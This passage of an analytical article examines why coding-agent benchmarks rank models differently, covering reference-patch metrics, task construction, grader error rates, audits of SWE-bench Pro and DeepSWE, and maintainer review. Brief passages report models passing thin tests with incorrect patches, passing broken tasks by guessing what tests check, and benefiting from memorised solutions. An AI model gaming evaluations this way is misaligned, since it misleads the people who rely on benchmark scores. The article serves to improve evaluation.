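A program's field can also affect how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Qwen3-Coder-480B on database work by 28.1% to 22.5%, although Gemini's overall average was almost nine points lower. But with ten models and eight fields, some reversals like this will be due to chance.

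### Measuring suites by their reference patches

Labels such as "bug fix" are crude because they cover both a one-line change and the reworking of a component that half the program depends on. In September 2026, Shayanfar and colleagues at Huawei and Queen's University in Canada published a way to compare benchmarks by their reference patches. They had wanted a benchmark to test how well agents implement features, but the public ones differed so much that the team could not tell which to use.

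They took 2,487 tasks from five suites. SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and SWE-Gym Lite (230) consist of GitHub issues. The other three all test feature implementation, but their builders meant different things by it:

- FEA-Bench (1,401 tasks) uses past changes that added components such as functions or classes.
- FeatBench (156 tasks) uses changes that altered existing functions without adding or deleting any.
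- FeatureBench (200 tasks) removes working code and asks the agent to restore it.

Six agents each attempted every task once, for a total of 14,922 runs. Three used Claude models in Claude Code (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and three used Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes in Qwen Code.

The comparison rests on three properties of a reference patch, which Shayanfar and colleagues call spread, novelty and centrality.

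Spread describes how a patch is distributed over the repository, and it has two parts. Normalised entropy measures how evenly the changed lines fall across the files. If the patch changes n files and p_k is the share of changed lines in file k, then

H = −(1/log₂ n) Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Entropy is 1 when every file has the same number of changed lines, and a patch to a single file counts as 0. The other part, radius, measures how much of the directory tree the patch reaches:

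R = directories on the paths to the changed files / all directories in the repository

Novelty is the share of changed lines that are additions:

Novelty = lines added / (lines added + lines deleted)

Centrality describes the code that the patch touches, using four shares. Fan-in is the number of times other modules import the changed modules, divided by all such imports in the repository:

Fan-in = imports of the changed modules / imports of all modules

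Fan-out is the same measure for the imports that the changed modules make. Churn is the share of commits in the previous 180 days that touched any of the changed files. Mass is the changed functions' share of the total size and complexity of all functions in the repository. The combined centrality value is the mean of the base-10 logarithms of these four measures.

As an example, take a patch to the duration library that changes 16 lines, 12 in `src/durations/parser.py` and 4 in `src/cli/main.py`. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and log₂ 2 is 1, so

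H = 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81

The paths to the two files pass through three directories: `src`, `src/durations` and `src/cli`. If the repository has 12 directories, the radius is 3/12, or 0.25. Splitting the 16 lines evenly between the files would raise the entropy to 1 without changing the radius. If the four lines were instead moved to another file in `src/durations`, the radius would fall to 0.17 and the entropy would stay the same. If 14 of the 16 lines are additions, novelty is 14/16, or 0.88. If the repository has 24 internal imports, and six are of the parser and none are of `main.py`, fan-in is 6/24, or 0.25.

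To compare whole suites, Shayanfar and colleagues measured spread by radius alone, because most patches in the two issue suites change a single file and so have an entropy of zero. They then sorted the five suites on each of the three properties, using a statistical procedure that separated suites only if they differed significantly and by at least 0.2 standard deviations. Each property produced four groups, so only one pair of suites shared a group each time, and no pair did so on more than one property. Seven of the ten pairs therefore differ on all three properties, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite, even though both are collections of GitHub issues. Some of these differences may be modest, since 0.2 standard deviations is conventionally a small effect.

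All six agents tended to succeed on tasks with low spread and low centrality. Shayanfar and colleagues measured the strength of each association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.35 across seven indicators and six agents, and all 42 associations were statistically significant. Entropy had the strongest association for every agent, so changes that fall evenly across several files seem to be particularly hard. For novelty, successes were relatively common among patches that mostly add or mostly delete code, while failures were concentrated among patches that mix the two. FEA-Bench supplied more than half the tasks, and the statistical tests did not adjust for that, so some of these associations may come from differences between suites.

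The same kinds of task were hard for all six agents, so a suite full of scattered changes would lower every agent's score but might not change their ranking. Shayanfar and colleagues established that suites contain different work, but that alone does not reverse rankings. The agents must also differ in their strengths, as Gemini and Qwen did on refactoring.

The agents did differ clearly in the patches they wrote. Haiku changed about as many files as the reference patch in 17% of its successful runs, Sonnet in 41% and Opus in 54%. The Qwen agents changed more than twice as many files as the reference in 60% to 70% of their successful runs. The benchmarks count all of these as equal successes, but a reviewer might not. Patch size also varied by suite. Among the 1,083 tasks that Opus solved, its patches tended to be larger than the reference on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench, where a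 third of the reference lines are comments and documentation.

All the tasks are in Python and come from public code. The three properties also describe only the finished change, not how vague the request was or how much knowledge of the business it required. Shayanfar and colleagues advise teams to repeat the measurements on their own code before using them to decide which tasks to hand to an agent.

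### What each way of making tasks selects for

Many of the differences between suites come from how their builders found the tasks. The most common method is to scrape them from merged changes. For SWE-bench Pro, Deng and Da's team looked for pairs of consecutive commits that together resolved an issue. The changes to test files became the hidden tests, and the rest became the reference patch. A change can therefore become a task only if somebody wrote tests for it at the time. The team also threw out trivial edits, so every task changes at least ten lines, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two.

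Scraped tasks also have to run years later on someone else's machine. Xu and colleagues began with about 50,000 merged changes from active, well-tested projects, and their automated builds worked for about 2% of them. Thirty experts then repaired what they could, which raised the share to about 8%, or 4,000 working environments. Projects with complicated dependencies are the most likely to drop out at this stage, and a lot of in-house company code probably has such dependencies.

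Writing tasks from scratch avoids these filters, but the mix of tasks then depends on what the writers choose. Datacurve finds writers for DeepSWE through a platform where programmers compete for bounties, and many of them are maintainers or core contributors of the projects they write about. Datacurve wanted long tasks, and its engineer James Shi acknowledged in a 2026 talk that the suite has too little refactoring and too few tasks where the difficulty is finding the bug. Engineers spend a good deal of their time on both.

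FrontierCode falls between these two methods. According to Lu and colleagues, its maintainers pick tasks by hand from chains of several merged changes and from free-form requests. The main set in the first version was the 100 hardest of 150 tasks, so scores on it provide little evidence about routine work. According to Cognition, version 2.0 covers more kinds of work, including security patches and performance improvements.

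Benchmark builders can also create a task by deleting part of a working codebase. FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines that existing tests cover, and at least ten of those tests must then fail. Faisal explains that FrontierCS 2 does something similar with research code and keeps everything the deleted part depends on. This method produces large tasks with tests that are known to work. But the agent has fewer design decisions to make, because the remaining code already fits the deleted part and most FeatureBench tasks keep the outlines of the deleted functions. Novelty in FeatureBench is close to 1 because restoring deleted code consists almost entirely of adding code. A team that mainly changes how existing features behave would learn more from FeatBench.

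### Prompt detail and patch size

Suites built from similar repositories can still be very different tests, depending on how much information the agent gets. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports Datacurve's averages for prompt length and patch size on DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro. The FrontierCode column below describes the first version, from June 2026.

| | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE | FrontierCode |
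|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 4,614 characters | 2,158 characters | About a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's |
| Guidance | Detailed requirements and, where relevant, the class and function names that the tests expect | The behaviour wanted, occasionally with a hint about method | A short request and the project's rules for tests and style |
| Languages | 4 | 5 | About 12 |
| Reference patch | 120 lines added, 5 files | 668 lines added, 7 files | Smaller than DeepSWE's |

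SWE-bench Pro provides about 38 characters of description for each line added by the reference patch, and DeepSWE provides about three. In one DeepSWE task, quoted in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the agent has to extend a small programming language called ABS so that slices of arrays and strings can take a step, as in `value[start:end:step]`. It has to find the relevant parts of the interpreter on its own. SWE-bench Pro's requirements, by contrast, give the exact wording of any error message that a hidden test checks for.

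Deng and Da measured the effect of this help by running two models on SWE-bench Pro, first with the full prompt and then with only the problem statement, leaving out the requirements and interface names. GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and Da attribute the drop to correct solutions that failed because they used names that differed from those in the tests. Some of the drop may also come from agents that misunderstood what was required, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. GPT-5 stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 3.2 points to 0.2, or one or two of the 731 tasks.

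Small instructions can also change how agents work. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each wrote their own tests to check their work in more than 80% of DeepSWE runs, without being told to. On SWE-bench Pro, where the prompt includes an instruction not to modify any of the tests, they did so in 28% and 18% of runs, respectively. An agent that gains a lot from checking its own work would be at a disadvantage on SWE-bench Pro, though nobody seems to have measured the effect on scores.

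The right amount of detail in a task description depends on how a team hands over work. Shayanfar and colleagues point out that interface hints are realistic if engineers normally design the interface before they delegate the rest. If engineers instead pass on a user's request unchanged, a suite with detailed hints doesn't test whether the agent can work out the design or find the right place for the change.

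### DeepSWE's wider spread of scores

When Datacurve released DeepSWE in May 2026, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 28%, and GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.6 24% each. Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro, solved none of the tasks. According to VentureBeat, the same models' scores spanned 30 points on SWE-bench Pro and 70 on DeepSWE. Datacurve argued that its suite exposed differences between models that developers already noticed in their daily work. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, soon replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index.

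*When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters*, an essay that is largely favourable to DeepSWE, objects that a wider spread does not prove a benchmark more accurate, because any sufficiently hard test will pull scores apart. It lists four models' scores on both suites:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8% | 28% |
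| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.2% | 8% |

Datacurve's comparison has a 30-point range that includes Haiku's 39%, so none of its scores can be above 69%. The SWE-bench Pro scores go higher, so they must come from different runs. Still, these four models rank in the same order on both suites, and only the gaps between them differ.

A wider gap between two models' scores makes it easier to establish which model ranks higher. If the SWE-bench Pro scores come from its 731 public tasks, GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 there is about 0.3 standard errors. On DeepSWE, the lead is about 2.5 standard errors, even though the suite has only 113 tasks. So DeepSWE gives much better evidence that GPT-5.5 was the stronger model on tasks like DeepSWE's, but the larger gap doesn't show that it was stronger on a particular team's tasks. The essay's better argument for DeepSWE is that long tasks with short prompts resemble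 the way developers delegate. That is persuasive for a team that hands over whole features, but much less so for one that mostly wants small fixes.

Haiku's drop to zero on DeepSWE has several possible explanations. VentureBeat suggests that mid-tier models had been doing too well on easier and possibly contaminated benchmarks. Datacurve's audit also found many more grading errors on SWE-bench Pro, which may account for part of the drop. But task size could explain much of it even without these factors. Deng and Da found that the gap between frontier and smaller models widened sharply once a task involved more than three files, and DeepSWE's reference patches average seven. Shayanfar and colleagues also found that Haiku's success depended more than any other agent's on how evenly a change was spread across files. Haiku could therefore score zero on DeepSWE and still be a cheap, adequate choice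 for one-line bug fixes. Two models that both score zero could also differ greatly on easier work, so a zero doesn't show how weak models compare.

Datacurve's review of individual runs suggests another way a suite's tasks can favour one family of models. Claude models missed stated requirements more often than the others, and GPT-5.5 missed the fewest. In about two thirds of Claude's misses, the prompt asked for two parallel things, such as synchronous and asynchronous versions of a function, and the agent built only one. A suite with many such prompts would probably favour GPT-5.5 over Claude, while one whose tasks each ask for a single change would not. The evidence is fairly thin, because a language model made these judgements and reviewed only roughly 90 runs per model.

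The top DeepSWE scores have since moved closer together. In November 2026, LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which collects published results for 32 models on the revised version, listed ten scores between 73.7% and 79.0%, a range not much wider than one score's standard error. Meta's Muse Wonder was first with 79.0%, Gemini 4 Argon had 77.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 had 74.3% and GPT-6 Astra had 74.1%. Meta, Google and Anthropic tested their own models, whereas Astra's score comes from Datacurve's leaderboard, so even the order of these four is uncertain.

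Muse Wonder led on DeepSWE but came fifth in Cognition's comparison on FrontierCode 2.0, 18.5 points behind Astra. The two suites differ in languages, task sizes and graders, and Meta's DeepSWE run may have used different settings from Datacurve's. The total scores alone are not enough to tell which of these differences caused the reversal.

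## Checking what the grader accepts

Two benchmarks could rank the same agents differently even when grading identical patches for the same tasks, because their graders make different mistakes or apply different standards. This may partly explain why Muse Wonder comes first on DeepSWE, which relies on hidden tests, and fifth on FrontierCode 2.0, which adds a rubric.

A wrongly accepted patch, or false positive, passes without doing what the task asked. For example, if the duration library's hidden tests did not include "1d 2h 30m", the patch that deletes only the first space would pass. A wrongly rejected patch, or false negative, does what the task asked but fails. This would happen if a hidden test checked for the exact error message "unknown unit: x", that wasn't in the prompt, and a complete fix printed "x is not a valid unit" instead.

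### When grading errors change the order

Let p be the share of an agent's patches that are truly correct, r the share of correct patches that the grader rejects, and a the share of wrong patches that it accepts. Out of all attempts, a fraction p(1 − r) is correct and passes, and a fraction (1 − p)a is wrong and passes anyway. So

Observed pass rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Collecting the terms in p gives a + p(1 − r − a). If r and a are the same for every agent, the observed rate is a straight line in p with slope 1 − r − a. If r + a is below 1, the slope is positive, so a better agent gets a higher score, chance aside. But the errors shrink every gap between agents. With r at 20% and a at 5%, a true lead of 10 points becomes an observed lead of 7.5 points.

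The order can change if the error rates differ between agents, as they do for two invented ones here.

| Agent | True success rate | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siskin | 60% | 20% | 5% | 48% + 2% = 50% |
| Dunlin | 55% | 5% | 5% | 52.25% + 2.25% = 54.5% |

Siskin correctly solves five percentage points more of the tasks than Dunlin, but it scores 50% and Dunlin scores 54.5%. If the grader rejects 5% of Dunlin's correct patches, Siskin loses its lead once it rejects more than 12.5% of Siskin's. Adding tasks would not correct the ranking, because a larger sample would only measure the same two scores more precisely.

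Accepting wrong solutions affects scores more than rejecting correct ones when the suite is hard, and less when it is easy. If an agent gets 90% of the tasks wrong, each additional percentage point of wrong solutions accepted adds 0.9 points to its score, while each additional percentage point of correct solutions rejected subtracts only 0.1. If an agent solves 80% of the tasks, a one-point increase in the wrong rejection rate has four times the effect of the same increase in the wrong acceptance rate.

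Grading errors probably affect some agents more than others. A model will pass overly specific tests more often if it tends to pick the same function names as the project's programmers or saw the original fix in training. Thin tests help a model that handles only the example in the bug report, because it scores the same as a model that also handles cases the report doesn't mention.

### Patches that pass because the tests are thin

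The most direct evidence of uneven errors comes from better tests written for an existing suite. *SWE-ABS* took 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, all from the top thirty agents, and ran them against stronger tests. A language model first wrote tests for lines that were related to each fix but that the old tests never reached. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, about one in five.

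One task was to change how Django, a web framework, sends a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The old test tried only a text password. Twenty-five patches passed it even though they failed on passwords stored as numbers, which they never converted to text.

Under the stronger tests, the leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro fell from 77.4% to 65.4% but rose from second to first. If the stronger tests are right, TRAE got 189 of the 500 tasks wrong, and the old tests accepted 83 of those attempts, or 44%. For Live-SWE-agent, they accepted 60 of 173, or 35%. The old tests therefore seem to have accepted wrong attempts at different rates for the two agents.

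Live-SWE-agent now leads by 16 tasks, one fewer than a typical pair of neighbours on this leaderboard needs for a significant difference, according to Liu and colleagues' analysis. The former leader's fall is also not very surprising. An agent is more likely to top a leaderboard if the grader has wrongly accepted an unusually large number of its solutions, so a new grader will tend to lower its rank.

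Stronger tests can also be wrong. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the new tests required details specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests before computing the results above. Even without the 53 tasks, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches, and 25 of the 30 agents changed rank.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had tried something similar a year earlier and found inadequate tests in only 26 of the 500 tasks. But it also found a fault in the script SWE-bench uses to decide whether a patch passes. The script searches the test log for each test's name and result, and it misread entries that ran over two lines. As a result, more than half the tasks had errors in their lists of tests, and 79 wrong patches had passed. Correcting the tests and the script changed the rank of about a quarter of the leaderboard entries and left the agents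 in first and second place tied.

A harder suite does not necessarily have better tests. *SWE-ABS* also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The Pro sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the drop on the whole suite would probably be smaller.

### Two audits of SWE-bench Pro

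In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter read the prompts, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents built on OpenAI's Codex examined each task several times, with access to its code and the ability to run its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five experienced software engineers looked at each task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

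The audit sorts the faults into four kinds. Overly strict tests require implementation details that the prompt never gave. Underspecified prompts omit a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer. Misleading prompts suggest the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. These three faults make the grader reject correct solutions. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so the grader accepts incorrect ones.

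In one task, the agent has to turn entries in a table of contents into Markdown, a simple text format. The prompt specifies the output down to individual spaces, and its examples have one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two spaces there, so an agent that follows the prompt exactly will fail.

The count may well be too low, particularly for wrong acceptances. Nobody rechecked the 445 tasks that the filter passed. The engineers and the agents also disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the suite and the agents in 4.1%. The drop that *SWE-ABS* measured suggests that even the engineers missed some low-coverage tests.

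*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that the prompts often require implementation details that no test checks. A patch that ignores those details can still pass. The same prompts can also leave out information needed for a fair test.

According to Deng and Da, Scale AI had people check that each test was relevant and gave the same result on every run. A test can pass both checks and still require the wrong number of spaces.

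OpenAI urged others to switch to SWE-bench Pro when it dropped SWE-bench Verified, but has now retracted that recommendation. Its audit counts faulty tasks but does not re-rank the models without them. A task that no correct patch can pass would do little harm to a ranking, because every agent fails it.

However, the top score shows that models pass many of the broken tasks. A pass rate of 80.3% is 587 tasks. If the engineers were right about 249 broken tasks, only 482 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Low coverage was the main fault in about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36 passes on tasks where the main fault was an unfair test or a bad prompt. The model may have guessed what the tests checked for or remembered the original code. Some models will be better at this than others, so r will differ between agents.

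Datacurve had audited the same suite in May, when it launched DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each of the two suites, ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and had a language model judge whether each patch really solved the problem.

| | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | How a true 10-point lead would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
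| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% | 6.8 points |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% | 9.9 points |

The last column applies the formula, assuming the error rates are the same for every agent. Grading errors can then explain part, but not all, of DeepSWE's wider spread of scores. DeepSWE's 70-point range would shrink to about 48 points under SWE-bench Pro's error rates, but SWE-bench Pro's actual range was 30 points. Wrong acceptances also can't explain how Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE, because a model that never wrote a correct patch would score only 8.5% on SWE-bench Pro.

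Datacurve has an interest in this comparison because it makes one of the two suites. The sample is also small. If faulty tasks tend to reject nearly every correct patch and sound tasks reject hardly any, the 24% effectively comes from 30 observations and has a standard error of about 8 points. However, OpenAI's larger audit also found many faults in SWE-bench Pro, so Datacurve's result for that suite is well supported.

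The low error rates for DeepSWE have less outside support. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each task's reference patch through that task's hidden tests, which took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. All 113 patches failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim installed it, four still failed, and they failed again when run alone. Kim could not tell whether the cause was a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in the environment since Datacurve built it. If those four tasks reject every correct patch, they alone would put r at about 3.5%, three times Datacurve's figure but far below 24%. Two weeks later, Datacurve released *DeepSWE v1.1*, which repaired outdated dependencies and removed unreliable tests from some tasks.

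Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes the audit's results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For SWE-bench Pro, the second score would be the most useful of these because it would show directly whether the order of models depends on the broken tasks.

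### What maintainers turn down

Better tests would still check only what a program does. For a March 2026 study, METR instead asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest (three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified) to review 296 patches that four Claude models and GPT-5 had written for 95 tasks. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each one. It asked them not to hold missing tests against a patch, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

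The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. On average, though, they rated these patches 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points on which reviewers differ.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this scale, models scored 24 points lower on average under maintainer review than under the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

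The formula also applies to human graders. If all the merged human patches were good, the maintainers' r was 32%, higher than Datacurve's figure for SWE-bench Pro. Even an error rate that high would not change the models' ranking if it were the same for every model.

The reasons for rejection differed by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its test-passing patches failed to fix the problem. They accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet. Many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

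The appendix gives some idea of how the order changed. It converts each model's results into a time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon under the tests | Time horizon under maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
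| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 leads under both graders, but GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. Three of the ten pairs of models switch order.

I would not be sure of much here beyond the leader's place and GPT-5's weakness on quality.

 

Time horizons also depend on how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and most of SWE-bench Verified's tasks are too similar in length to measure that well. METR treats only the overall drop as robust. With about 60 reviewed patches per model and roughly half accepted, the difference between two models' acceptance rates has a standard error of about 9 points, so only a gap of about 18 points would be distinguishable from chance. GPT-5 and Opus 4 differed by only one patch in how many passed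 the tests, so a small change could reverse their order.

METR does not claim that the agents cannot write mergeable patches, since better prompting might fix many of the problems. It also does not consider the comparison with humans fair, because the agents had a single attempt and human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. It does not say that people should stop using benchmarks to compare models.

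The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a re-analysis of METR's data, notes that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for any later model. More recent evidence comes mostly from rubrics. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 70 refactoring tasks. On the tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the time. The share of patches that met all the essential rubric items was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower, often because the agent left old definitions behind or did only half of the restructuring. The size of this drop varied enough between models that it can easily change their ranking.

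Public projects provide more data, but it is harder to interpret. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests (proposed code changes) and tracked the merged ones for 90 days. On several measures of code quality and later maintenance, the five commercial agents differed more from one another than agents did from humans. Merge decisions are an imperfect measure of an agent's work, however. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually examined 717 pull requests from agents and found that some were merged only after reviewers gave feedback or added their own commits, while others were rejected for reasons related to the project's workflow.

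### How FrontierCode grades a patch

FrontierCode tries to put a maintainer's likely objections into a rubric before any agent attempts the task. Lu and colleagues describe several kinds of check.

| What the rubric checks | How | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs hidden tests | All of them pass |
| Existing features, build and formatting | Runs the project's own commands | They finish without an error |
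| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the old code | They fail |
| Scope | Limits the files and the number of lines that may change | The patch stays within the limits |
| Code quality | A language model compares the patch with a written criterion | Its score reaches a threshold |

Each rubric item is either a blocker, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or an ordinary criterion with a weight. Suppose a rubric gives five points for passing the hidden tests, two for staying within the right files, one for a useful new test and two for extending the duration library's existing parser. The patch that adds a second parser instead misses only the last two points. It scores 80% if extending the parser is an ordinary criterion, and zero if it is a blocker.

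The agent's tests have to fail on the old code because a test that passes there does not detect the bug. This is an easy way to catch empty tests, but it works less well for new features, because any test that calls a new function will fail on code that lacks it, even if the test checks nothing else.

To reduce wrong rejections, a tool called mutagent uses a language model to adapt the hidden tests, or the program itself, to the names and wording that the agent chose. The tests then run as usual. This should help with the kind of strictness that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro, but the tool could wrongly accept a patch if the model hides a real fault while adjusting a name. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) similarly uses an agent that follows experts' instructions to write tests suited to each patch.

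Before a task enters the suite, its author acts as a lazy or adversarial programmer and tries to get the rubric to accept a bad patch. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference patch, to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. Four more solutions must receive different scores between 0% and 100%. Other reviewers then check the task, and a Cognition researcher does the final review.

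A single blocker can decide the result of a task, as it did in the C++ project's task about printing warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently failed that task because it called the new `LOG_WARNING()` function for only the first line of a long warning. The maintainer would call the rejection correct, but anyone who thinks the patch is good enough will call it wrong. Because the model makes the same choice each time, it loses all credit for the task, which is worth up to one point on a suite of 100 tasks. Another reviewer might have asked for a two-line change and then merged the patch.

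In version 2.0, Cognition kept this method but made the standard stricter by adding criteria for thoroughness, which cover what an agent should infer from the prompt and the code. For example, if the prompt reports a bug and a parallel piece of code has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Users probably want this, but it is close to what OpenAI counted as a fault in SWE-bench Pro, where hidden tests checked for requirements that the prompts left out. The difference is whether a competent engineer could have inferred the requirement, and engineers will not always agree about that.

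More blockers also mean more chances for a wrong rejection. If each blocker independently had a 2% chance of failing a good patch, ten blockers would reject 18% of good patches and fourteen would reject 25%. Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers than the first version, so each one has to be more reliable to keep the overall rate of wrong rejections the same.

Cognition audited the prompts, reference patches and criteria more rigorously for the new version. The reference patch now differs from the change the project merged in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers often found subtle mistakes in the merged changes, including one security vulnerability, which they reported to the project. FrontierCode's standard for "mergeable" can therefore be stricter than the one the projects have applied in the past.

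### The 81% claim and the question of taste

Lu and colleagues use 81% for two different claims in their announcement. In one place, they write that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. In another, they write that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors, which include false negatives, than other leading benchmarks.

The difference affects how much of a model's true lead shows up in its score. If both error rates were 81% below Datacurve's figures for SWE-bench Pro, FrontierCode would accept 1.6% of wrong patches and reject 4.6% of correct ones, and a true 10-point lead would show up as 9.4 points. If only the rate of wrong acceptances were that much lower, the same lead would show up as 7.4 points.

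Lu and colleagues conclude that FrontierCode gives the most accurate ranking available. A low average error rate does not establish that, because a ranking also depends on whether the errors fall evenly across agents, on chance and on the mix of tasks. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim either, since Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified flawed and FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info". Still, checking for bad patches that pass and good ones that fail is serious quality control, and it is reasonable to believe that FrontierCode makes fewer obvious mistakes than a suite scraped from old commits.

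Maintainers' personal taste is a harder problem. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary on the launch, objects that the rubrics make the score very subjective, because maintainers decide what is a blocker and how much everything else counts. Lu and colleagues accept that rubric design is subjective. Their checks cannot fully remove the problem, because the same person writes the rubric and the solutions that test it. If that person has an unusual dislike, both will probably reflect it.

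METR's results give a rough idea of how much maintainers can differ. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer did all the reviewing. Some of that variation may come from the tasks rather than the reviewers, and the two would be hard to separate in a suite with only one or two maintainers per project.

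The language model that judges code quality also favours some styles of code over others. If it favours the style of its own model family, r will be lower for that family, and this bias would affect every task, unlike one maintainer's dislikes. FrontierCode limits this risk by using ordinary tests wherever it can. Raghavendra and colleagues have three experts review each task and drop any rubric item that at least two of them consider invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive, which protects more directly against one person's taste.

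Another test of the objection is whether different people's rubrics produce the same ranking. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 tasks with blockers and weighted criteria, most of which can be checked by running code. Every grader had to give the reference solution full marks and an untouched repository zero, and nearly half also had to classify lazy, adversarial or alternative patches correctly.

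Four of Pigott's models also have published scores on FrontierCode 2.0. Cognition's list includes Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 adds Claude Fable 5.1, at 32.4%. Opus 5.5 ranks first on both suites, followed by Astra, Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match one time in 24, so the broad order probably does not depend on the taste of Cognition's maintainers. The order of the top two is less certain. Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 67.3% to 63.7% on Pigott's suite, which is not a statistically significant gap, and by only 2.7 points on FrontierCode 2.0, where a few maintainers' decisions about what to make a blocker could put Astra first.

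## Leaked answers, tuning to the test and who runs the benchmark

Even a perfect grader can produce a misleading ranking if some agents already have the answers or have practised for that particular test.

A model's training data may include solutions to benchmark tasks. Most suites take their tasks from public GitHub projects, which model developers also use as training data. Suppose two invented agents, Linnet and Pipit, could solve 60% and 55% of a suite unaided, and each also passes any task whose solution it has memorized. If both have memorized a random 20% of the tasks, they score 68% and 64%, and Linnet stays ahead. If Linnet has memorized 5% and Pipit 20%, they score 62% and 64%, and Pipit moves ahead. Signs of this contamination include a model reproducing a reference patch and scoring lower on tasks newer than the model.

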